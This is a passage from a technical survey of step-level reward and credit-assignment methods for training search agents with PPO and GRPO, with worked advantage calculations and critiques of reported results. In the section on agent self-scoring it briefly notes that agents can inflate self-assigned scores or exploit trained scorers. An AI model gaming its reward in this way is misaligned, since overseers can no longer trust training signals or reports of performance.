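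The test set contained 400 questions that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had failed. With Qwen3-8B, average exact match was 31.4% for CW-GRPO, 29.9% for GRPO and 30.2% for PPO. With Qwen3-1.7B, the scores were 22.3%, 21.0% and 21.1%, respectively. The larger model's 1.5-point gain over GRPO equals six questions out of 400, although each score averages four attempts per question.

Removing either test lowered the larger model's score below that of plain GRPO, to 29.2% without retrieval utility and 28.6% without reasoning correctness. Wang and colleagues conclude that both tests are necessary. They may be right, but ruling out chance would take repeated training runs. During training, the judge gave no credit to about 14% of the searches in successful rollouts.

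### CriticSearch: judging with hindsight

The judge in *CriticSearch* receives the correct answer and the whole rollout, including what happened after each search, which helps it recognise searches whose value became clear only later. It marks a search as good if it contributed to the answer or found partly useful information, and as bad if it was redundant, misleading or badly worded. The good searches in a rollout share a bonus of 1. A step's advantage is a quarter of its share plus three quarters of the usual GRPO advantage, so good searches in failed rollouts receive some credit.

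However, a judge that is given the correct answer may penalize sensible exploration. One agent had to name a rock band that formed in Oxford and reached number 5 in the UK charts. It first checked Radiohead, found that they came from Abingdon, and then checked Supergrass, the correct answer. The judge could mark the Radiohead search as a wrong direction, although ruling out the most famous candidate was reasonable.

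The same rollout contains an error that a judge that scores only searches would miss. In its reasoning, the agent wrote that Supergrass had reached number five with "Alright", but the passage it had just retrieved gave the single's peak as number two. The search was still useful, and the final answer was right.

A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on HotpotQA averaged 35.3% exact match over the four multi-hop sets without a judge, 36.6% with a judge that did not see the correct answer, and 38.4% with the full method. Most of the 1.8-point gap between the last two comes from Bamboogle, where they differ by seven questions. Training without the judge collapsed after around 400 steps, so some of the judge's benefit may come from more stable training.

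The judge was normally an instruct model of the same size as the agent. Replacing it with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the smaller agent's average from 34.3% to 36.5% but lowered the larger agent's from 38.4% to 37.7%. The paper's text nevertheless describes the larger judge as better on average. The drop again came from Bamboogle, as scores on the other three sets rose.

### SmartSearch: novelty and usefulness

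*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) scores each search with a simple rule and a judge model. The rule marks a search as redundant if too many of its documents appeared in earlier results. The judge, which sees the correct answer and the rollout so far, then decides whether the query looked for something the final answer requires and whether the results contain it. A search has to pass both the rule and the judge. Unlike HiPRAG, SmartSearch can count a search as necessary even if the model already knows the fact it looks for.

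One question asks which actor in *An Annapolis Story* was born on 15 February 1914. The query "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy" returned the American politician, born in 1965. Adding "actor" to the query found the right man. The judge would fail the first query, despite its sensible purpose, because the results must be about the intended person.

A rollout with a correct answer starts with a reward of 1 and loses a fixed amount for each bad search. A rollout with a wrong answer starts at 0 and gains the same amount for each good search. Both adjustments are capped. Unlike HiPRAG's bonus, this reward can differ between rollouts with wrong answers.

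SmartSearch also uses the judge's written explanations to rewrite bad queries, and the agent then continues from the new query. Before reinforcement learning, the agent imitates rollouts in which every search scored well and then trains on pairs of better and worse rollouts.

This preparation accounts for much of the final performance. The 3-billion-parameter agent already averaged 33.5% exact match on the four multi-hop sets before reinforcement learning, compared with 30.1% for StepSearch. Standard GRPO raised its score to 34.8%. Adding only query rewriting gave 35.1%, adding only the step reward gave 35.8%, and adding both gave 37.5%. The step reward therefore added 1.0 point to standard GRPO and 2.4 points to GRPO with query rewriting.

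### PRO-Step: a scorer trained to check documents

Researchers can also train a model specifically to score steps. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer to check whether each step is logically sound and supported by the retrieved documents. Such a scorer should catch errors like the one about Supergrass's chart position.

For training data, Kim and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and kept the 31,728 complete ones. A larger model, QwQ-32B, labelled every step as correct or incorrect and explained why. They kept the steps after the first error, which earlier methods for training step scorers discarded, because a search agent can recover from a bad query by writing a better one.

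They then tested whether existing step scorers could do the same job. They generated 128 rollouts for each of 500 questions from three datasets, and used two scorers to choose between the answers: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was built for mathematics, and VersaPRM, which covers several domains. When the program picked the highest-scoring rollout, both scorers did worse as the number of rollouts grew, and often did worse than a majority vote. Kim and colleagues explain that these scorers check whether reasoning is coherent but not whether the documents support it. With more rollouts, one containing plausible but invented claims is more likely to get the highest score.

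Weighting each vote by a rollout's lowest step score works better. The table shows F1 with 128 rollouts per question.

| Selection | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 49.2 | 54.6 | 43.9 |
| Vote weighted by VersaPRM | 49.5 | 53.9 | 43.4 |
| Vote weighted by the PRO-Step scorer | 50.8 | 59.5 | 46.5 |

The PRO-Step scorer's advantage is largest on HotpotQA, which supplied some of its training questions, so familiarity with the data may explain part of the advantage. Familiarity would not explain why the other scorers got worse with more rollouts. Their decline is therefore the stronger evidence that skill at checking mathematics does not carry over to checking facts against documents.

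PRO-Step explores several next steps from the same point and pairs better ones with worse ones. It then trains the agent on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of PPO or GRPO. DPO makes the better step more probable relative to the worse one. Average exact match over five question sets was 34.5% with the scorer and 32.7% when the preferences depended only on the F1 of the final answers. This 1.8-point gain is a better measure of the scorer's contribution than the comparison with Search-R1, which scored 32.0% but used a different training algorithm and different data.

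### Scores from the agent itself

EvalAct (March 2026) and SubSearch (April 2026) take the step score from the agent instead of a separate judge, which avoids running a second model. But an agent that misreads a passage may also misjudge the step based on it, and any method that directly rewards high self-assigned scores also rewards inflated ones. Agents can exploit separately trained scorers too, as a later section explains.

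### How accurate the judges are

All five methods with a separate judge use yes-or-no scores, but their checks against human judgement vary a great deal.

| Method | Judge | Measured agreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPRAG | GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini | 98.3% on over-searching and 95.6% on under-searching, from 200 rollouts | 13% of training time |
| CW-GRPO | gpt-oss-120b | 93 of 97 searches | 66% more GPU-hours than GRPO |
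| CriticSearch | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B or 7B | About 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and less for the 7B judge, from 20 rollouts | 16% more time per training step at 3B, 3% less at 7B |
| SmartSearch | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on scores from Qwen3-32B | Over 80%, from 100 rollouts | Using Qwen3-32B directly takes nearly five times as long |
| PRO-Step | 8B scorer, trained on labels from QwQ-32B | Labels compared with Claude Opus 4.7 instead of people (kappa 0.61) | Labelling 31,728 rollouts and training the scorer |

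HiPRAG's 98.3% accuracy at detecting over-searching is weaker evidence for its detector than its 95.6% accuracy at detecting under-searching. Its trained agents over-search in only about 2–6% of their search steps, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right at least 94% of the time. Under-searching is a harder test because roughly a third of the steps without a search contain an error.

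The CW-GRPO figure comes from one annotator and only from successful rollouts, where steps are probably easier to judge. Wang and colleagues also refined the judge's instructions during this calibration, so agreement on new rollouts could be lower. PRO-Step's kappa of 0.61 means the two models agreed substantially more often than chance would predict, but they could share the same mistakes.

CriticSearch's agreement may be lower partly because its task is harder, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a search contributed. Even its 7-billion-parameter judge matched human scores better than assigning the final-answer reward to every step did. The judge was about as accurate as averaging the results of ten new continuations from each step, which takes far more computation.

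Moderate judge errors seem to do limited harm. When Wu and colleagues replaced HiPRAG's judges with 4-billion-parameter models, judge accuracy fell to 96.5% on over-searching and 92.5% on under-searching, but the trained agent's accuracy fell only from 64.1% to 63.4%. They suggest that weaker judges sometimes miss false statements, which lets the agent stop searching too early.

The agreement figures don't separate good steps marked as bad from bad steps marked as good, though these errors would push training in different directions. They also don't show whether a judge stays accurate as training changes the agent's behaviour. HiPRAG uses the same judges to train its agents and to measure their search errors, so the reported drop in those errors could be partly due to the judges missing some, a problem that doesn't affect the gain in answer accuracy.

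Training can depend less on a judge if the judge only chooses which part of a rollout to examine and doesn't score it. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge picks a segment of the rollout, and new continuations determine how much extra credit the segment gets. A poor choice may still waste computation or miss an important step. SLATE, covered two sections later, also combines a judge with branching rollouts.

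## How step scores enter the PPO and GRPO updates

A step score affects the model only after the training program converts it into an advantage for particular tokens. Depending on the conversion, the same score can reward one query, everything the agent did up to that point, or the whole rollout. PPO has a standard conversion, while researchers using GRPO have tried several.

### Placing step rewards in PPO

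PPO accepts a reward at any token, so step rewards need no new algorithm. StepSearch (Wang et al.) puts each search's reward on the last token of its round, and puts the answer's F1 and the keyword score on the last token of the output. All other tokens get zero reward. The value model learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards, and generalised advantage estimation passes both kinds of reward back to earlier tokens.

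Suppose an agent makes three searches and then answers correctly. The third search repeats an old page and finds almost nothing new, so its reward is −0.30. In the table, each round is a single action, the discount $\gamma$ is 1, the keyword score is left out, and the predictions are invented.

| Part of the rollout | Reward | Predicted reward still to come | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
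|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Second search | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Third search | −0.30 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Answer | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At $\lambda=0$, the first search's advantage is its own reward plus the change in predicted future reward, $0.35+0.50-0.60=0.25$. At $\lambda=1$, its advantage is the sum of all rewards from that search onward minus the initial prediction, $0.35-0.03-0.30+1.00-0.60=0.42$. The second search has a slightly negative reward but a positive advantage, because it raised the predicted future reward from 0.50 to 0.70.

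At $\lambda=1$, the penalty for the third search also lowers the advantages of the first two, because a reward affects the tokens before it but not those after it. If the answer had been wrong, every advantage in the last column would fall by 1, and the good first search would get −0.58. At $\lambda=0$, only the answer's own advantage would change, to −0.90. The wrong answer would affect earlier searches only later, through the value model's revised predictions.

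StepSearch does not report its values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, but it builds on the Search-R1 code, which sets both to 1. The choice of $\lambda$ matters more in practice than in this example, because PPO applies $\lambda$ once per token rather than once per step. With $\lambda=0.95$, a reward 100 tokens after a given token is weighted by only $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, so the reasoning at the start of a long round would get almost no direct credit for the search at the end.

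### Adding the scores to a rollout's total in GRPO

GRPO has no value model to carry rewards backwards. The simplest solution is to add the step scores to the final-answer reward before comparing rollouts, as HiPRAG and SmartSearch do. Huang and colleagues, who developed the evidence coverage score, write this as

$$R_i=r_i+\alpha\sum_t e_{i,t},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)+\epsilon}.$$

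Here $r_i$ is the F1 of the answer in rollout $i$, and $e_{i,t}$ is the coverage that search $t$ added. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.25, and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. Every token the model wrote in the rollout gets the same $A_i$, regardless of which search added coverage.

Take four rollouts of a question with three sub-questions. All four answers are wrong, with an F1 of 0, and the final coverage is 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0. With the final-answer reward alone, this is a tied group and every advantage is zero. With coverage added at $\alpha=1$, the mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is

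$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4167^2+0.0833^2+0.25^2+0.25^2}{3}}\approx0.319.$$

Dividing each deviation by 0.319 gives advantages of about 1.31, 0.26, −0.78 and −0.78. The update now favours the rollouts that found more evidence, but it also makes their wrong answers more probable. The first rollout's answer tokens get an advantage of 1.31, close to the 1.5 a correct rollout gets when the other three fail.

### Why a small bonus acts at full strength in a tied group

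One might expect a smaller $\alpha$ to make this update gentler, but in a tied group it makes almost no difference. Let $I_i$ be the total coverage of rollout $i$, with mean $\bar I$ and standard deviation $s_I$ in the group. The equal answer rewards cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean, which leaves

$$A_i=\frac{\alpha\,(I_i-\bar I)}{\alpha\,s_I+\epsilon}=\frac{I_i-\bar I}{s_I+\epsilon/\alpha}.$$

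The weight $\alpha$ appears only in $\epsilon/\alpha$, which is 0.000004 at $\alpha=0.25$, while $s_I$ is 0.319. Halving the update would require reducing $\alpha$ to about 0.000003.

When the answers differ, the weight works as intended. The table compares the group above with one that has the same coverage but a correct answer in the second rollout.

| Group | $\alpha$ | Rollout 1 (coverage 2/3) | Rollout 2 (coverage 1/3) | Rollouts 3 and 4 (coverage 0) |
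|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All wrong | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.26 | −0.78 |
| All wrong | 1 | 1.31 | 0.26 | −0.78 |
| Only rollout 2 right | 0 | −0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Only rollout 2 right | 0.25 | −0.28 | 1.48 | −0.60 |
| Only rollout 2 right | 1 | 0.26 | 1.31 | −0.78 |

In the second group, a weight of 0.25 reduces the penalty on the first rollout, and a weight of 1 turns it into a reward for a wrong answer. To measure how often such reversals would happen, Huang and colleagues recomputed the advantages of 3,840 saved rollouts. At $\alpha=0.25$, prerequisite coverage reversed the sign of 1.02% of the nonzero advantages, and answer match reversed 2.49%. At $\alpha=1$, the figures were 4.62% and 7.29%. The number of tied groups that produced an update was the same at every positive weight they tried.

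Ties among answers with an F1 above zero raise a different problem. Of the 332 tied groups in that sample, 149 were of this kind, and prerequisite coverage produced an update in 28 of them. In those 28 groups, it penalized some answers because the agent had found less of the annotated evidence, even though their F1 matched the rest of the group's. This may be desirable if the agent guessed, but not if it used a good source that the annotation missed.

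The cancellation comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. RLOO does not do this, so it would keep the bonus small. At $\alpha=0.25$, the four wrong rollouts would get about 0.14, 0.03, −0.08 and −0.08, compared with 1 for a single correct answer among three failures. PPO does not divide by the standard deviation of one question's rollouts either, which fits the earlier result that halving HiPRAG's bonus in PPO training removed nearly all of its benefit.

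### Crediting only the query that earned the score

Huang and colleagues also tested a local version, which leaves the answer's advantage as it is and adds a second term to the tokens of each query:

$$A_{i,k}=A_i^{\text{out}}+w\sum_t \mathbf 1[k\in Q_{i,t}]\,\frac{L_{i,t}}{|Q_{i,t}|}\,\ell_{i,t}.$$

$A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the answer, $k$ is a token, and $Q_{i,t}$ is the set of tokens in the query of search $t$. The indicator $\mathbf 1[k\in Q_{i,t}]$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. The local score $\ell_{i,t}$ is $e_{i,t}$ standardized by the mean and standard deviation of the scores of searches at the same position in other rollouts. $L_{i,t}$ is the length of the full tool call, including the function name and brackets around the query, and $w$ is 0.5.

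In the tied group above, suppose every rollout makes two searches. The first rollout finds one fact with each search, and the second rollout finds one fact, with its second search. The scores for the first searches are 1/3, 0, 0 and 0, which standardise to 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The scores for the second searches are 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, which standardise to 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. If each query takes up half of its tool call, $L/|Q|$ is 2 and cancels the weight of 0.5.

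| Rollout | Coverage added to the total: every token | Local: first query | Local: second query | Local: reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.78 | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0 |

The local version gives different values to the second rollout's useless first query and its useful second one, and it no longer reinforces wrong answers. The program applies the weight $w$ after standardising, so the weight still has an effect in a tied group. Halving $w$ would halve every number in the local columns.

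Comparing searches by position can be unfair when the agents have already found different things. If the first rollout had found both facts with its first search, its second search would have added nothing. If the second rollout then caught up with its own second search, the first rollout's second search would get −0.5, the same as a search from a rollout that had found nothing. The next section covers methods that avoid this by comparing searches made from the same state.

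A query gets no local credit when only one rollout reaches its position, when all the searches at that position score the same, or when its rollout runs out of room before finishing. If the agent puts several queries in one call, the search tool runs only the first, and the others get only the answer's advantage.

The reasoning before a query gets no local credit either, although it largely determines what the agent searches for. It is unclear whether this is a good choice, because ECA-Step, which scores searches by the probability of the answer, did worse when it credited only the query.

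### A separate advantage for each turn

Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, divide a rollout into turns and give each turn its own advantage. They call their version of GRPO Multi-Turn GRPO, or MT-GRPO. In their experiment, the agent reasons and searches once in the first turn, then reasons again and answers in the second. The advantages are

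$$A_{i,1}=A_i^{T}+\lambda_O A_i^{O},\qquad A_{i,2}=A_i^{O}.$$

$A_i^T$ is the search reward standardised within the group, $A_i^O$ is the answer reward standardised the same way, and $\lambda_O$ is the weight on $A_i^O$ in the first turn. The first turn gets credit for the answer because the search influences it, but the answer turn gets no credit for the search because the search is already over by then.

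The search earns 0.2 if the call runs without an error and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The answer earns 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for containing an accepted answer, and up to 0.4 for correct formatting. If four rollouts earn equal answer rewards but only one search returns the answer, that search turn gets an advantage of 1.5, the other three search turns get −0.5, and all four answer turns get 0.

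Zeng and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA for 300 steps, with 21 rollouts per question. They compared MT-GRPO with ordinary GRPO trained on only the answer reward, and with GRPO trained on the sum of both rewards. The first two percentage columns below are the published average rewards converted into shares of questions.

| Model | Search ran without error | Accepted answer in the results | Exact match |
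|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 19% | 4.7% |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, sum of both rewards | 100% | 74% | 33.5% |
| MT-GRPO | 100% | 79% | 50.1% |

Neither baseline in this table matches the abstract's description of baselines that fail to call the tool and reach 20–30% exact match. The answer-only agent gradually stopped searching and ended up worse than the untrained model. This failed training run is weak evidence against final-answer rewards, since Search-R1 and ReSearch learned to search with rewards based mainly on the answer.

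The comparison with summed rewards is fairer because both agents had the same rewards and differed only in how the program divided the credit. MT-GRPO's searches returned an accepted answer only about 4 points more often, yet its exact match was 16.6 points higher, so most of the improvement seems to come from the answer turn. With summed rewards, a successful search raises the advantage of whatever answer follows it, whereas MT-GRPO bases the answer turn's advantage only on the answer. Part of the gain could come from shorter answers, since this version of exact match ignores only differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

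The experiment allowed a single search on questions that mostly need only one. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gives a version for $K$ turns, intended for agents that talk to users and call various tools. Turn $k$ gets the answer's advantage plus the standardised rewards of that turn and all later ones before the last:

$$A_{i,k}=A_i^{O}+\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}A_{i,l}^{T}.$$

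*MARSHAL* (2025), which trains models by self-play in games, adds up the rewards and then standardises the totals. It gives two reasons for not standardising turn by turn. Fewer rollouts reach later turns, which makes the statistics there noisy, and comparing only the immediate rewards at one turn misses that turn's long-term effects.

Summing over later turns, as in the formula above, partly answers the second objection. The first objection remains and applies equally to the local credit of Huang and colleagues. If only two rollouts reach a third search, dividing by the sample standard deviation gives the better one 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, no matter how little their scores differ.

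### Other methods called MT-GRPO

Later papers use the name MT-GRPO for different methods, including some without step rewards. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Multi-Turn GRPO copies the final reward of a rollout to every turn. *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the name in the same way. *SLIC* (2026), which trains models to optimise analog circuits, also gives every turn the same reward, but that reward can be the sum of the step rewards. All three methods are ordinary GRPO applied to rollouts with several turns, so Search-R1 with GRPO would also count as MT-GRPO in this sense.

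*MTDrive* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, uses the similar name mtGRPO for a method that standardises each turn's reward and applies it only to that turn's tokens. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which introduced CalibAdv, describes MT-GRPO as sampling several actions from the same state at every turn, whereas Zeng and colleagues' May 2025 version samples complete rollouts. A score listed under "MT-GRPO" in a results table is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

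### Standardising gains and answers separately in IGPO

IGPO, the method that rewards increases in the probability of the correct answer, combines its rewards in two stages. First, Wang and colleagues standardise the gains and the answer rewards separately. Let $g_{i,t}$ be the gain from step $t$ of rollout $i$, and let the answer come in turn $T$ with reward $r_i$:

$$\tilde r_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{g_{i,t}-\mu_{\text{IG}}}{\sigma_{\text{IG}}} & \text{if } t<T\\[2ex] \dfrac{r_i-\mu_O}{\sigma_O} & \text{if } t=T.\end{cases}$$

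The mean $\mu_{\text{IG}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{IG}}$ cover all the gains in the group, from every step of every rollout. IGPO therefore has enough values to compare even when few rollouts reach a late step, unlike methods that standardise by position. The second stage adds up the standardised rewards from each step to the end of the rollout, with a discount $\gamma$ for later ones:

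$$\tilde R_{i,t}=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,\tilde r_{i,k}.$$

All the tokens that the model wrote in step $t$ get $\tilde R_{i,t}$ as their advantage.

The two searches in the earlier example had gains of +0.8 and −0.3. If the gains in the group have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised gains are 1.2 and −1.0. If the answer is wrong and its standardised reward is −0.5, the advantages are as follows.

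| Part of the rollout | Standardised reward | Advantage, $\gamma=1$ | Advantage, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.58 |
| Second search | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Answer | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With $\gamma=1$, the good first search gets a negative advantage because of what happened after it. Wang and colleagues used this value without tuning it. A smaller $\gamma$ would reduce this effect, but it would also give less credit to searches that help only several steps later.

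With $\gamma=1$, the intermediate log-probabilities cancel. If $f_{i,t}$ is the average log-probability of the correct answer after step $t$, the advantage becomes

$$\tilde R_{i,t}=\frac{f_{i,T-1}-f_{i,t-1}-(T-t)\,\mu_{\text{IG}}}{\sigma_{\text{IG}}}+\tilde r_{i,T}.$$

The term with $\mu_{\text{IG}}$ depends on how many searches remain. When the average gain in a group is positive, each extra search that changes nothing lowers its own advantage and those of all earlier steps, by $0.2/0.5=0.4$ in the example. When the average gain is negative, such a search raises them. IGPO thus has a small built-in penalty or bonus for searching longer, and which one applies can differ from one question to the next.

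Standardising the two kinds of reward separately keeps one from dominating the other, since F1 lies between 0 and 1 while a change in log-probability is unbounded. Wang and colleagues tested this with gains measured as changes in probability, which are on a similar scale to F1. Separate standardisation raised average F1 from 58.7 to 59.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 47.6 to 48.0 for the 3-billion-parameter model, though the paper's text gives the second gain as 0.7 points rather than 0.4. Switching to log-probabilities while keeping the rewards separate raised the scores further, to 60.2 and 48.9. They did not try log-probabilities with joint standardisation, where they expected the mismatch in scale to be worst, so the test probably understates the benefit of separate standardisation.

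Standardising the two rewards separately also sets the balance between them. The gains have the same overall spread in every group, however much or little they differed beforehand, and there is no weight for reducing their influence. Because an early step is also credited with the gains of all later steps, the gains can outweigh the answer reward in a long rollout.

### Reversing or rescaling the answer's advantage

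In all the methods so far that use step scores, a good score can outweigh a bad answer, so that training reinforces a search from a failed rollout. Other methods rule this out. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, multiply the answer's advantage $A$ by a factor that depends on the step's credit $c$:

$$\tilde A=A\,\big(1+\mathrm{sign}(A)\,c\big),\qquad 0\le c\le C<1.$$

A step earns credit if it was the first to retrieve a document that the agent later cites as evidence and that a judge model accepts as supporting a known fact. The credit increases the step's positive advantage in a successful rollout and moves its negative advantage closer to zero in a failed one. Because $c$ is always below 1, the factor multiplying the advantage stays positive, so the advantage never changes sign. The table compares this rule, at $c=0.4$, with a local term of +1 or −1 on a query.

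| Answer's advantage | Rescaled with $c=0.4$ | Local term of +1 | Local term of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (right answer) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 (wrong answer) | −0.3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 (tied group) | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Xu and colleagues also considered adding a fixed amount to the advantage of each credited step, but rejected this because it makes a negative advantage positive whenever the amount added exceeds the advantage's magnitude. This is most likely when the rollouts in a group earned nearly equal rewards. Raising the advantage's magnitude to a power, $\mathrm{sign}(A)|A|^{1-c}$, preserves the sign but moves many advantages in the wrong direction. At $c=0.4$, an advantage of 1.5 would shrink to 1.28, while one of −0.5 would become −0.66, so the rule would reward a useful search less in a successful rollout and punish it more in a failed one.

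Rescaling limits the damage that a faulty score can do. If the judge wrongly credits a useless search in a failed rollout, training still discourages that search, only less strongly. With a local term, the same mistake can lead the model to repeat the search. However, rescaling can never encourage a good search in a failed rollout, and earlier estimates suggested that nearly half of the searches GRPO penalizes are helpful. Rescaling also has no effect in tied groups, where the advantages are all zero.

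STAMP also does little about useless steps in successful rollouts. Xu and colleagues found that 83.5% of the steps in correct rollouts produced none of the evidence they were looking for, yet these steps keep their full positive advantage. Wang and colleagues' CW-GRPO usually gives such steps no credit.

A compromise is to add a term too small to reverse the sign of most advantages. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) adjusts the advantages of individual tokens by at most 0.1. With exact-match rewards, the smallest nonzero advantage in a group of $n$ rollouts has a magnitude of $1/\sqrt n$, when only one rollout succeeds or only one fails. That is 0.45 for a group of five and 0.25 for a group of sixteen, so an adjustment of 0.1 could reverse the sign only in groups of more than 100. F1 rewards can differ only slightly between rollouts,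 so with them reversals remain possible even in small groups.

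## Estimating the value of a step by comparing branches and matched states

Scores based on document lists, answer probabilities and most judge models don't test whether the agent can use what a search found. Running several continuations after the search and counting how many end in a correct answer gives a more direct estimate of the search's value. If two searches start from the same point, with the same evidence gathered, the difference between their success rates estimates how much better one is for the current agent.

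### How noisy the comparison is

Suppose an agent tries two first queries on the fragrance question. Query A names the fragrance, while query B vaguely asks about singers with perfumes. The training program runs four continuations from each. Three succeed after A and one succeeds after B, so the estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25. The difference is 0.5, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{4}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{4}}\approx0.31.$$

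If both queries had a 50% chance of success, a gap at least this large would still appear 29% of the time. Smaller differences are harder to detect. If the true success rates were 60% and 40%, the worse query would score higher 17% of the time and tie another 23% with four continuations each. Reducing the standard error in the example to 0.1 would take about 38 continuations per query.

These errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but they slow training. Ties also remain a problem, since eight continuations that all fail give no signal.

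### Tree-GRPO: branching from random steps

Tree-GRPO, from Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds such branches into training. For each question, it samples $M$ complete rollouts, each of which becomes a tree. It then picks $N$ search steps at random in each tree and runs a new continuation from each, repeating this $L$ times. The result is $M(LN+1)$ rollouts. A continuation starts halfway through a rollout on average, so the expected cost, measured in complete rollouts, is

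$$M\Big(1+\frac{LN}{2}\Big).$$

The paper's formula omits $M$ from the second term, but the budgets in its experiments match the version given here. Two trees, each with two extra branches, produce six rollouts in total on a budget that would otherwise cover four.

Tree-GRPO standardises each final-answer reward twice, once within its tree and once across all the trees, and adds the results. The example corresponds to two trees, each with three extra branches that all happen to start after the first search.

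| Rollouts | Within the tree | Across both trees | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A, three right | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| Query A, one wrong | −1.50 | −0.94 | −2.44 |
| Query B, one right | 1.50 | 0.94 | 2.44 |
| Query B, three wrong | −0.50 | −0.94 | −1.44 |

Query A appears in four rollouts and accumulates credit from all of them, as *TreeHCA* (2026) also explains. If the rollouts are equally long, the within-tree advantages cancel, leaving an average of 0.47 for query A and −0.47 for query B. The advantages don't cancel for later steps. The one continuation that succeeded after the poor query gets the largest advantage, because it did better than the others from the same starting point.

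Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA and compared Tree-GRPO with ordinary GRPO at equal budgets. The table shows average exact match on the four multi-hop sets, with Tree-GRPO using the best tree shape they tried at each budget.

| Budget in complete rollouts | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

Tree-GRPO with a budget of 4 beats GRPO with a budget of 16 on these questions, though not on single-lookup ones (50.0 vs. 51.2). The gap at a budget of 2 is so large mainly because GRPO fails to learn to search repeatedly when it has only two rollouts per question. At a budget of 4, the gain was only 1.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues have since retested Tree-GRPO and GiGPO and got less favourable results, which a later section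 covers.

Part of the gain comes from having more rollouts. With a budget of 4, standardising only across trees gave 33.8, and adding the within-tree comparison raised this to 36.8. More than half of that increase comes from Bamboogle, where it amounts to eight questions. Training collapsed when it used only the within-tree comparison. Each tree had three rollouts, and three independent rollouts with a 10% chance of success would tie 73% of the time. With seven rollouts per tree, the within-tree comparison alone trained successfully and scored 34.6.

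The branches also need to start between steps. When Ji and colleagues let them start at any token the model had written, the average fell to 22.2, well below ordinary GRPO.

### ReasonRAG: branches as preference pairs

Comparing two branches resembles DPO, the preference method that PRO-Step uses. Ji and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one winning and one losing continuation, whose probabilities $p_{\text{win}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ add up to 1. Both methods then update the model in the direction

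$$w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_{\text{win}}-\nabla_\theta\log p_{\text{loss}}\big).$$

The weight is $w=p_{\text{win}}\,p_{\text{loss}}$ for the within-tree comparison and $w=p_{\text{loss}}$ for a version of DPO without its usual reference model. When the model rarely produces the winning continuation, the first weight is small and the second is close to 1.

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) introduces ReasonRAG, which applies DPO to branches collected before training. It explores possible queries, evidence extractions and answers with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends a tree and uses the results to decide where to explore next. Each step gets a score that favours short paths to a correct answer, and pairs of better and worse steps form a fixed dataset. According to Zhao and colleagues, a stronger model generates the rollouts. ReasonRAG calculates no advantages and the agent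 doesn't produce new rollouts as it learns, so it is not a policy-gradient method.

In the example, the pair would rank query A above query B. Standard DPO would treat this pair the same whether A had won by three successes to one or by four to none. If the result was a fluke, the wrong preference would stay in the dataset throughout training.

### GiGPO: finding matched states in separate rollouts

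*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which makes similar comparisons without running extra branches. It samples separate rollouts, finds states that occur more than once, and compares the actions taken from each. Like IGPO, it credits each action with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per action. It then subtracts the mean of these sums among actions from the same state, optionally divides by their standard deviation, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

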